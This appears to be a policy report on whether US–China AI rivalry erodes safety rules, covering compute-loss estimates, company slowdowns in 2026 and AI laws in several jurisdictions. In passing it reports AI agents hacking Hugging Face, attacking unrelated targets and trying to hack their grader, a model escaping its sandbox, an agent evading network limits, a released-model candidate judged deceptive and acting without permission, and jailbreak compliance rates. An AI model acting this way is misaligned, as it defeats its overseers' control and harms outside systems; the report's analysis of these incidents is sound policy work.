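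A company that loses 2% of its compute once falls slightly behind and stays there, but if rules make it work 2% more slowly, it loses about a week every year. With a 10% slowdown, it would lose more than five weeks a year, and a seven-month lead would last nearly six years if China kept its present speed. So even if Krishnan's objection is right, modest rules need not be decisive within the next year or two. He offered no measurement of how large the slowdown would be.

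A reader of Alexander's blog who knew many AI researchers doubted that the rules would slow development much, because the leading laboratories already did nearly everything on Alexander's list voluntarily. If so, making those measures compulsory would barely slow the laboratories, but it would also improve safety less than it appears to.

Alexander made an exception for laws that burden the users of AI. His example was Colorado's 2024 act against algorithmic discrimination, which he thought would make schools, hospitals and small firms afraid to adopt AI. He believed China hoped to win by putting slightly worse models to better use, and that an American advantage in chips would not counter that strategy.

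### Turning compute into days

The following calculation is this report's own and combines figures from IFP and Alexander. A 16-fold advantage is four doublings, so if it is worth 13 months, each doubling is worth 3.25 months. A developer that gives up a fraction f of its compute therefore loses 3.25 × log₂(1/(1 − f)) months.

| Compute given up | Doublings lost | Time lost |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.03 | 3 days |
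| 10% | 0.15 | 15 days |
| 25% | 0.42 | 6 weeks |
| 50% | 1 | 3.25 months |
| 75% | 2 | 6.5 months |

On these figures, Alexander's rules would set American laboratories back about three days. The laboratories would have to give up around three-quarters of their compute to lose an entire 6.5-month lead.

The calculation assumes that every doubling of compute is worth the same amount of time, that the lost compute would have been as useful as the rest, and that China's pace doesn't change. It also assumes that the rules reduce only compute. If a law makes a developer stop work for a month, the developer loses a month regardless of how much time a doubling is worth.

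Alexander himself believes a tenfold advantage is worth one to two years, which would make the 2% loss a delay of three to six days. Evidence on software gives a similar result. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates that better methods halve the compute needed to reach a given level of capability every two to three months, so a developer with half the compute could reach that level about two to three months late. But Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that different assumptions can change some such estimates nearly tenfold. If doubling compute were worth ten times as much time as IFP's figures imply, the 2% loss would mean a delay of about a month.

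### What if the United States slowed down on purpose?

Pacing would shrink the lead more than testing and disclosure would. But subtracting d from L overstates the loss if China advances partly by copying. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* that the present gap matters less than the gap that would exist after an American slowdown. Predicting that gap requires separating what China can do with its own chips, talent and data from what it gets from the United States.

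ChinaTalk examined how two American policies would affect the country's lead. The first would restrict what developers use to make progress, by limiting their compute or their use of AI to automate AI research. ChinaTalk concludes that this would use up a good part of the American lead but probably not all of it. The calculation above is consistent with this for compute, since halving it would use up about half of a 6.5-month lead. The effect of limiting automated research is harder to estimate, because nobody knows how much such research will speed up progress.

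The second policy would make companies test new models for longer before releasing them. Development would continue inside the laboratories, so this is not pacing, but Chinese companies would have to wait longer for new models to copy.

Suppose China is seven months behind the best American system, and American companies switch from releasing models immediately to holding each one back for six months. If China could advance only by copying released models, it would fall to 13 months behind the best system in an American laboratory. If it learned nothing from released models, it would stay seven months behind that system but only one month behind the best released model. The American lead in the laboratory would not shrink in either case. IFP estimates that copying recovers about half of the compute advantage, which suggests a result somewhere between the two.

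The delay could still hurt American companies by reducing the income that pays for their chips, although ChinaTalk doubts that all of the lost sales would go to Chinese rivals. The delay would also do nothing to prevent accidents inside the laboratories, where the newest systems would run before anyone had finished testing them.

If American companies stopped development completely, Chinese companies would keep catching up for a while because they could still learn from the models already on sale. To move ahead, they would then need to make progress on their own, with a small fraction of the compute.

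Anthropic believes that new defences against copying have cut the data that distillers collect by 90–99%, although it expects distillers to find ways around them. ChinaTalk notes that developers can hide a model's reasoning but not the code it writes, which a rival can test and train on. If the defences hold, the American lead should grow towards IFP's 13 months, leaving more time for safety. But China would no longer be copying American models, so it would not slow down when America did, and each month of American delay would shorten the lead by closer to a full month.

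### When a few weeks might matter

Recursive self-improvement could change these calculations. If AI made research ten times faster, a developer that stopped for six weeks would lose about 14 months of progress at today's pace. Losing 2% of its compute would be less serious, because faster research would also help it catch up sooner. People who expect such an acceleration should therefore worry much more about compulsory waiting than about tests that run alongside development.

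But a six-week delay would lose the race only if the rival was less than six weeks behind at the start of the acceleration. Epoch has never measured a gap of under four months. The AI Futures Project also doubts, in *Why America Wins*, that China could make enough advanced chips of its own to matter by 2027. Another of Krishnan's readers questioned whether arriving first would decide the outcome, since a rival that began improving itself a few months later but at a faster rate would eventually overtake the leader, unless the leader had used the time to buy up the world's chips or sabotage its competitors.

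The true gap might also be smaller than it looks. A Chinese laboratory could have a secret model much better than its public ones, although this is less likely given the evidence that Chinese companies release their models quickly. Theft is a more serious possibility, because a spy who copied the weights of the best American model could erase most of the lead overnight. This could happen however fast the American developer worked, so it is a poor argument against safety rules in general. A rule that made developers guard their weights better would slow them somewhat but could preserve the whole lead.

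Opponents of regulation can also argue that small rules lead to larger ones. Alexander allowed for this, but only by doubling his estimate. If his estimate was five times too low and the rules took 10% of compute, the loss would still be about two weeks. The bigger risk is a licensing system that makes developers wait for permission to train a new model, since a seven-month wait could use up the whole lead.

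### What would dropping the rules gain?

Even if regulation slows a country down, abolishing it gains the country little unless the extra speed is useful. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) argues that politicians and companies make three false promises for what he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice": a lasting technological lead, faster innovation and greater national security.

Abiri argues, as Arbel and Tokson do, that AI capabilities spread too quickly for a lead to last. He cites Stanford University's AI Index, in which the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months. The 2026 edition put it at 2.7%, according to The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). These percentages make the race look closer than it is, since the gap measured by Epoch never fell below four months in the same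 period. But Abiri's argument only requires that rivals catch up within months, because a country that permanently gives up a safeguard then gains only a temporary advantage.

Abiri argues that clear rules reduce uncertainty and attract investment, and that companies find good governance makes development smoother. Much of the research he draws on concerns environmental regulation. One review he cites found that such rules generally had small effects on competitiveness and could encourage cleaner technology. This supports Alexander's view that sensible rules would reduce a lead only slightly, but it is weak evidence that AI rules would make developers faster. A car maker that invents a cleaner engine has a better product to sell, but testing an AI model for dangerous abilities may only delay its release.

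Abiri's reply to the claim that a lead brings security is more persuasive, because it does not depend on how much regulation slows development. In the near term, he expects unregulated AI to help hostile states with cyberattacks and disinformation. Later it could help small groups make biological weapons, and eventually competing developers might deploy systems they cannot control. An American lead does not protect Americans from a dangerous American system or a stolen one. But Abiri has to assume that regulation would prevent a good share of these harms. Krishnan doubts that the rules now proposed would do much to prevent a catastrophe, and if he is right, even a three-day delay may not be worth accepting.

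The size of the lead may matter less to politicians than whether they feel safe. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, said the United States was only six to nine months ahead, so "every month counts". Yet 80,000 Hours points out that he also pushed to loosen restrictions on Nvidia's foreign sales, and more chips for China could shorten the American lead by months.

In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* (2026), Qian reports asking people in Washington how far ahead the United States would have to be before it could safely slow down. Nobody had a clear answer, and many instead pointed to some other Chinese strength, such as talent, electricity or data. Qian finds these fears exaggerated. For example, of 100 Chinese-born or Chinese-educated AI researchers working at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. China generates about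 twice as much electricity as the United States, but it lacks the advanced chips to turn that power into an AI lead. Qian worries that people will keep using "get ahead first" as an argument against slowing down, however large the lead becomes.

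## Does a country or company that is ahead use its lead for safety?

The conditional version of the race argument assumes that a country with a comfortable lead will use some of it to make AI safe. In the Oxford model, a leader automatically takes more precautions as its lead grows. Real governments and companies have to choose to do so, and several faced that choice in public in the autumn of 2026.

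### Getting ahead in order to slow down

Under the lead-first strategy, the United States first widens its lead, partly by holding China back, and then uses some of the extra time for testing and alignment. The main tool is export controls, which forbid companies to sell certain goods abroad without a licence. According to Transformer, the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips and expertise partly because it believed the first country to reach human-level AI would gain irreversible dominance. Because export controls slow China without slowing American research, they appeal to people who want time for safety.

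Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026) makes a detailed case for the strategy. Anthropic thought the United States and its allies might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 if they closed two gaps. One is in the chip controls, which smugglers evade and which cover sales of chips but not remote access to them in foreign data centres. The other is distillation, which Anthropic wanted Congress to declare illegal when companies do it without permission.

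Anthropic argued that a wide lead would help safety because, in a close race, companies would feel pressure to release models without careful testing and governments would hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. It also argued that a wide lead would give Washington more influence over safety in China. Anthropic considered Chinese developers less careful than American ones. Only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results as of 2025. In US government tests using a common trick for getting round safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models.

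Anthropic set a target for the size of the American lead but didn't say how much of it to use for safety. In its hopeful scenario for 2028, American laboratories release far stronger models and their lead keeps growing. That may give governments "breathing room" to write rules, as Anthropic says, but no one in the scenario gives up any of the lead.

In June, Amodei proposed in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that independent testers check every large model for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could make the other three arrive sooner. The government could block a model that failed, as it can ground an unsafe aircraft. Until then, Anthropic had mostly supported laws that make developers disclose their safety procedures, because it feared that stricter rules written too early would miss the real dangers. Amodei changed his mind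 after Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, proved very good at finding flaws in software.

In the same essay he called for tighter chip controls and a coalition of democracies that would share chips among its members and deny them to adversaries. He therefore proposed pursuing binding regulation and a wider lead at the same time.

### The call to pace the frontier

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) described how the agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that graded them. The damage was small, but Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents with similar faults could take over the entire internet. He also believed that AI had been advancing drastically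 faster since about the summer, because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors.

Amodei thought that earlier calls for a pause, in 2023, had made little sense because the models of the time were too simple to teach researchers much about alignment. Current models were capable enough to study, so an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. He did not want to halt training. His plan had three steps, which he said need not happen strictly in order:

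1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety promises. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to how fast AI can advance unchecked.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

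The extra year or two was longer than the United States' lead, which outside estimates that summer put at four to seven months. If American developers took a year longer to reach a dangerous level of capability and China kept its pace, China would get there first. Amodei insisted that a slowdown must not let this happen. According to *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* in The Indian Express, he wanted to prevent it with chip controls, better protection against theft and measures against distillation.

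A slowdown would also leave China less to copy. In *America First*, mtslive thought this might be enough to preserve the American lead, but called the idea speculation. In early 2025 Amodei wanted a long lead before slowing down, but by September 2026 he was willing to slow down without waiting for one.

Amodei's rivals quickly agreed. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to admit independent evaluators too. The day before Amodei's essay appeared, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that Altman had raised the idea of a joint voluntary pause with his own staff. Elon Musk, who runs the developer xAI, wrote "Dario is right", but Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* pointed out that this committed him to nothing. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft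 also backed the idea.

### How Washington and Beijing answered

President Trump refused the next day. He told reporters that the United States was leading China in AI and said "I want to keep it that way", according to WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). AP's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* reported that he also suggested winning would itself help deal with the risks. Trump treated the lead as something to protect, whereas Amodei wanted to use the time it provided.

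Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, warned that if Congress rushed to regulate, "we will lose the race to China". He preferred that the companies lead in making AI safer. David Sacks, now co-chair of the president's science council, told the companies they could slow down if their unreleased models frightened them, but should "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". He thought fear of lawsuits was part of their motive.

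Trump rejected a slowdown, but his government was willing to encourage some outside scrutiny, so his refusal was narrower than some of his language. In July he was considering tighter controls because of the Hugging Face breach, though he was already worried about falling behind China, according to *Trump weighs tighter AI controls but warns against falling behind China* (Sinkewicz, 2026). In September he said "we can put guardrails" on AI, though he later wrote that the only one it needed was a strong and smart president. By the end of November the White House had issued an accord that, by Amodei's account, advocated steps across the industry similar to his embedded evaluators.

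Beijing objected to what Amodei paired with the slowdown. He had written that a Chinese lead would put the world in grave danger, and had asked for China's cooperation while urging Washington to keep denying it chips. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun accused him of fearmongering. The Global Times, a state-run newspaper, called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI, according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asked, if the United States wants help with safety while restricting China's access to compute, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?"

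Chinese officials were also worried about AI. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, warned that foreign systems could now find software flaws on a large scale and endanger China's critical infrastructure. But his warning was about what other countries might do with AI, and a government with that fear could respond by building stronger AI of its own. Diplomacy continued despite the hostile replies, and at a summit later in September the two governments took steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

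### What the companies held back

OpenAI had started to slow down before Amodei's essay. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company paused frontier training and moved resources to safety in August, after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox (the closed environment where developers test a system). PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* details the pause, and thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* describes two further decisions a few weeks later.

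| When (2026) | Company | What it held back | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Two weeks of reinforcement learning on models meant for release, and its largest planned training run | It needed time to secure its research systems |
| September | OpenAI | Training of its most capable models | An agent got past internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot |
| About a week later | OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model was more deceptive than its predecessor and acted without permission |
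| November | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model, for at least six weeks | Precaution, with no incident behind it |

In thezvi's judgement, the decision to drop GPT-6.1 Astra left Anthropic clearly ahead with Claude Opus 5.5. He proposed that Anthropic release no stronger model until the end of the year unless a rival caught up. Anthropic released a stronger model in November.

But on 30 November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the long and costly first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities, from November to January, and would delay it further if he was not satisfied with progress on safety. Dozens of engineers had moved from improving capabilities to safety, security and related work, and more than 100 other employees were following them, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown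 in AI Development* (2026). The company also found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its own systems.

If Anthropic had stopped all progress for those six weeks, it would have used up about a fifth of a 6.5-month lead over China. It used up less than that because, as Amodei acknowledged, smaller-scale research continued.

Anthropic also adopted a 14-day waiting period before using a new advanced model to help build the next ones. Amodei himself recommended 60 to 90 days, according to Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says*. The evaluation group METR had found that AI help made Anthropic's models improve nearly twice as fast. At that rate, 14 days without any AI help would set the company back about a week. The actual delay would be shorter because its researchers could still use the older models, so the wait slows Anthropic little at present.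 It would cause a longer delay, and do more good, if each new model sped up research much more than the last.

Amodei said that voluntary steps would never bind the whole industry, and he proposed five principles for a federal law:

- Developers would assess risks before training a model and before using it internally, as well as before selling it.
- Government agencies or licensed private testers would examine models, and a regulator could forbid the release of a dangerous one.
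- Evaluators would work inside each company.
- Speed limits, such as the waiting period, would prevent AI from improving itself without restraint.
- The law would regulate the pace of the frontier itself.

He still called a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

A few hours later Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own statement, *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed shared safety standards and limits on how much more capable than people a superintelligence should become. They also thought it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" and acknowledged that countries had a growing stake in having the most capable systems. A limit on AI's final capability would not limit how fast developers build it, so they could still race each other to reach that limit.

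Other companies did less. There is little public evidence that Google DeepMind slowed its work. Hassabis had supported a coordinated slowdown, which does not oblige his company to slow down alone. Google also planned to found a safety standards body with OpenAI and Anthropic by early 2027. Meta was speeding up in August while OpenAI paused, according to a PYMNTS headline. Musk's xAI had raised $20 billion to accelerate its work.

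### Did being ahead make anyone more careful?

These delays are hard to reconcile with the claim that nobody can deliberate about safety in a close race. OpenAI voluntarily stopped training its best models when it had a strong American competitor and Chinese models were only a few months behind. But the delays were short, and the companies could end them whenever they liked. That makes them weaker evidence about regulation than a law that survived a close race would be.

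Sceptics can also explain the delays as self-interest rather than concern for humanity. Altman described dropping GPT-6.1 Astra as a normal business decision, since users would not have liked the model. Anthropic had raised $81.3 billion on the stock market 11 days before announcing its delay, and had reason to look responsible. Sacks may well be right that companies fear being sued over a damaging cyberattack. If so, that supports regulation, because it means legal liability can make developers more careful during a race.

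The episode reflects worse on the conditional version than on the companies. OpenAI slowed down after accidents and lost some ground to Anthropic as a result. Anthropic released a stronger model while it was ahead and only later delayed the next one. The American government believed it was leading and gave this as a reason to keep going. In these cases an alarming incident prompted more caution than a comfortable lead did, which fits Amodei's 2025 hope that proof of danger could change behaviour. It also counts somewhat against Tan's prediction that even a serious accident would not slow a race, although the Hugging Face breach was a minor accident and neither government slowed down.

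Nobody has yet tested the strategy with a two-year lead, and a government that felt secure might behave differently. But nobody Qian spoke to in Washington could say how large a lead would be enough. Amodei admits that companies face a related problem. A leading developer has more influence over its competitors' safety practices, but by staying ahead it also pushes the whole field to go faster.

### Slowing down together

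AI Impacts asked why Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Amodei, the heads of the main American laboratories, don't simply agree to slow down if they all want to. It thought four such powerful people could probably arrange and police a pause.

One obstacle to companies slowing down together is antitrust law, which forbids competitors to make agreements that restrain trade. Companies that agreed to delay their products could look like a cartel restricting supply, whatever their motives. Amodei presumably had this in mind when he called some forms of coordination "legally challenging" and said they would need government support. So Sacks's remark about permission is right about a company that slows down alone, but may not be right about several that agree to do it together.

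Companies can avoid part of the antitrust risk by acting separately and in public, as Anthropic and OpenAI did when each promised to admit evaluators. This works for measures that barely slow a developer down. A developer that gives up months of progress needs more assurance that its rivals will do the same, but antitrust law makes an enforceable agreement among them risky. Congress could exempt safety agreements or impose the same limits on everyone. Either would require the government's help, and in September the government did not want a slowdown.

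### Does seeking a lead make the rival race harder?

In *The Hopium Wars*, Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a founder of the Future of Life Institute, objects to the whole strategy of an "entente", Amodei and RAND's term for a coalition of democracies that secures its supply of chips and gains a clear advantage in powerful AI. Tegmark thinks this strategy is bad for American security even if one cares only about American interests. He argues that an announced attempt to get ahead makes the rival race harder, and that "the only winners will be machines" if the two countries race before anyone can control the result.

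Beijing's response to the pacing essay lends him some support. Chinese officials treated its appeal for shared caution as an attempt to contain their country, largely because it came with chip controls. China's refusal of Nvidia's H200 chips also suggests that it is now determined not to depend on American suppliers. Anthropic replies that Beijing launched its big programmes to build a chip industry years before the controls existed. That is good evidence that the controls did not start the competition, but they could still have changed China's effort.

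The main defence of seeking a lead is that a country without one has nothing to bargain with. Anthropic expects talks with Beijing to go best when the United States has a large advantage, and Aschenbrenner wanted to offer China a deal only after an American victory was certain. The argument has some force, because a government that expects to win has little reason to accept limits. But it also depends on the leader's willingness to give something up in exchange. Chips are what China most lacks, and Amodei wants to pursue cooperation while "holding the line on export controls", which rules out the most valuable offer.

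His June essay did propose that countries outside the democratic coalition could eventually join and share its chips if they met its standards. One standard is that members reject AI-powered repression, and Anthropic itself says China's government uses AI to censor speech and police ethnic minorities. Beijing would have to change how it governs before it could join, which is much more than a safety agreement would need to require.

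## Which safety laws have been passed or dropped during the race?

The strict version of the race argument is that rivalry eliminates every rule that slows development. Laws can test this directly, unlike the companies' voluntary slowdowns. From 2023 to 2026, the US federal government mostly tried to remove AI rules, while several US states, the European Union and China adopted them.

### Washington against the states

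In October 2023 President Biden issued an executive order that required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the federal government. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office, according to a note in the US Code that CustomsMobile reproduces. Three days later he signed *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), which directed officials to find and undo whatever agencies had done under Biden's order. Its stated aim was "global AI dominance", but it does not mention a rival. Republicans had promised the repeal in their 2024 platform, partly because they thought Biden's order imposed left-wing ideas.

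In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. OpenAI and Google argued that differing state laws made it harder for American firms to compete with China. The ban was the top priority for companies including Microsoft and Meta, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025). But a handful of Republican senators objected that it would let deepfakes spread, endanger jobs and violate states' rights, as The Markup reported in *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025). On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill.

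That margin exaggerates the opposition, because Ted Cruz, the Republican who had led the effort, joined the majority after his compromise with a fellow Republican collapsed. He then listed China, California's governor and a teachers' union leader among those who "hated the moratorium", according to PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*. He did not mention the many Republican governors, attorneys general and state legislators who had also opposed it. A second attempt, through the annual defence bill, failed later that year, according to Tech Times's *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

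After Congress refused to block state AI laws, Trump tried to do so by executive order. In *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), signed on 11 December, he told the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws. He wrote that the country was "in a race with adversaries for supremacy" and that to win, its companies must be free of "cumbersome regulation".

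The order doesn't mention China, but Trump did when he signed it. "China is unified because they have one vote and that's President Xi," he said, according to NewsNation's *Trump signs order to fight state AI laws* (2025). His complaint was about the number of regulators. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Signs Order Seeking to Limit State-Level AI Regulation* quotes him as saying that companies needed "one source of approval or disapproval" and adding, "Frankly, you can have disapproval too". His argument favours one national rule over fifty state rules, and a single federal agency with the power to reject dangerous models would satisfy it.

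Trump's executive order to block state AI regulation achieved little directly. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, responded that "an executive order can't block states" (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* reports that the task force started work in January 2026, but the official list of offending state laws stalled. ABC News reported in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) that by June states were regulating AI more than before.

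Colorado did retreat from its 2024 act against algorithmic discrimination, the only state law that Trump's order singled out. xAI and the Justice Department both sued over the act. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, Colorado replaced it with one based mainly on giving people notice. The new version drops "many important safety and testing requirements", according to the privacy group EPIC, quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

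Federal pressure may have hastened the change, but National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026) reports that Colorado's governor already worried when he signed the act that it would hamper innovation in the state. The act mostly concerned decisions about individuals, such as hiring and lending, so its fate is weak evidence of how rules for frontier developers would fare.

### From California's veto to Illinois's audits

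The first serious attempt to restrict frontier models in an American state failed. California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in August 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut down their largest models and forbidden them to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, and he didn't mention China in his veto message.

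A year later Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower law. New York and Illinois followed with similar ones.

| Law | Takes effect | Main duties of the largest developers |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours |
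| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and, from 2028, pay for an independent audit every year |

The Californian and New York laws impose their heaviest duties only on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. In both states the fine for a first violation is at most $1 million, which is 0.2% of revenue for a company at that threshold. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) gives the New York figures. Fines this small are unlikely to deter a leading developer, so the laws depend more on embarrassing developers and giving officials and courts grounds to act.

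Opponents of state AI safety bills cited competition with China. OpenAI wrote to Newsom in August 2025 that Chinese companies would benefit if inconsistent state rules slowed their American competitors. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman, argued that New York's bill would help China win the race.

Both bills lost their strongest provisions before they became law. California's legislators dropped a requirement for outside audits. New York's legislature had voted to forbid the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first offence. Governor Kathy Hochul had the prohibition removed and the fines cut by 90%. She presented the changes as a way to set a common standard with California. The warnings about China may have added to the pressure for these changes,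 but companies had commercial reasons to want them anyway.

Illinois then adopted the kind of audit that California had dropped. Its law, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require independent safety audits of frontier models, as Mondaq's *AI* (2026) notes. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, gives the law's timetable.

### Congress after the midterms

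Congress has never passed a law to prevent catastrophes from frontier AI. The leading proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House in July 2026. It grew out of a broader draft they published in June. Erin Houchin, a Republican supporter of that draft, used the race to argue for a federal safety law. She said America should "not regulate ourselves into falling behind China" through fifty different state laws, according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*.

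The duties in the bill increase with the size of the developer, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) from Trahan's office:

- Anyone who has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations would publish a report on the capabilities and risks of each new model.
- A developer that also had revenue above $50 million and had spent at least $1 billion on AI in three years would publish a safety framework and undergo an annual audit of whether it complied.
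- Above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, a licensed outside body would continuously assess whether the developer's precautions were good enough.

Fines for breaking these rules could reach $1 million per violation per day. The secretary of commerce could also suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent risk of catastrophe. The bill defines a catastrophe as a single incident of certain kinds, such as a model evading its developer's control, that causes at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

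A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, unless the secretary found a new reason to renew it. Together they would stop work on a model for about four and a half months, which is most of a 6.5-month lead over China. But an order would apply to one developer while its American rivals kept working, so the country would lose much less time than the company. The country could lose more if every leading model posed the same danger, because the secretary might then have to stop several developers at once.

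As introduced, the bill would also have barred states from imposing new duties on developers to disclose catastrophic risks, hire auditors or report incidents. It was aimed at laws like the three in California, New York and Illinois. Trahan has since proposed letting stricter state laws stand. Her rewrite would also require disclosures and audits of recursive self-improvement, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

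In the November elections Democrats won at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. In *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, Trahan (2026) argued that voters had backed guardrails and that her party could not wait until 2028 to provide them. But Trump can veto a bill, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. Even if every Democrat voted to override, they would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

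Some other bills go much further. One by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a federal agency is in place to protect the public, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Another would require developers to keep the ability to shut their systems down, a requirement Newsom vetoed in 2024.

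In early December there was still no consensus on what a final law should contain, WPXI reported in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms*. Meanwhile, the federal government was relying on a voluntary accord that Trump and the heads of the main AI companies had signed in September.

### Europe keeps its frontier rules and delays others

The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024. France, Germany and Italy had tried to replace binding duties on the most general models with codes of conduct, because they were worried about European companies' ability to compete with American ones. The final Act kept the binding duties, which require developers of the most powerful models to test them, reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

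The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate a model, restrict its sale, and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month. A company with $10 billion in turnover could be fined up to $300 million, far more than a first fine in California.

These are the strongest legal powers over frontier models of any Western law described here, and they apply to American companies that sell in Europe. They are weaker evidence of how a racing government behaves, because no European developer is close to first place. An American company could also keep a model out of Europe while using it at home.

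The EU did retreat on other uses of AI. A package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus took effect in July 2026 and postponed the duties for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess borrowers. Most of these duties were due to apply from August 2026 but will now start in December 2027, or in August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

Competitiveness was an open motive for the change. The Commission presented it as part of a drive to simplify European law, after a 2024 report by Mario Draghi, former head of the European Central Bank, warned that Europe was falling behind the United States and China. But the Commission's specific reason for the delay was that the technical standards and national authorities were not ready, so companies would have had to obey rules without knowing exactly how to comply. The Omnibus left the main safety duties for frontier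 models in place.

### What China regulates

When Trump signed his order against state AI laws, he said that Xi Jinping did not face similar restraints, according to News From The States. Xi does not have to contend with competing state legislatures, but Chinese developers do face binding rules. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to follow interim measures. Services capable of influencing public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms with the authorities. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated content, both visibly and in the file's metadata.

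China also weakened its rules to help its developers. The April 2023 draft of the interim measures required generated content to be true and accurate. The July version required only effective steps to improve accuracy, and it exempted systems that companies develop but don't offer to the public. A general AI law appeared in the State Council's legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, but not in the plan for 2025.

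The exemption matters most for frontier risks, because a Chinese laboratory can train and use a dangerous model internally without triggering these measures. The security assessment also mainly covers content, including political content. China's *AI Safety Governance Framework*, first published in 2024 and revised in 2025, discusses loss of control and the use of AI to help make biological and chemical weapons, but it is guidance, and developers face no penalty for ignoring it.

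China therefore checks public chatbots before release more strictly than any American state does, while the American state laws focus more on catastrophe. Neither country has a law that limits how fast developers may advance. Americans who fear that disclosure rules will hand victory to an unregulated rival are wrong to think China is unregulated, but China's present laws don't show whether it would match an American limit on training.

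### How much does rivalry explain?

| Measure | Outcome by December 2026 | Part played by the race argument |
|---|---|---|
| Biden's executive order | Revoked | Stated aim was American dominance |
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed | Absent from the veto message |
| California SB 53 | Adopted without audits | Opponents cited China |
| New York RAISE Act | Adopted without its ban on risky releases | Opponents cited China, but the governor's stated reason was consistency |
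| Ten-year ban on state laws | Blocked | Supporters cited China and lost |
| Colorado's discrimination act | Weakened | Federal order cited the race and "ideological bias" |
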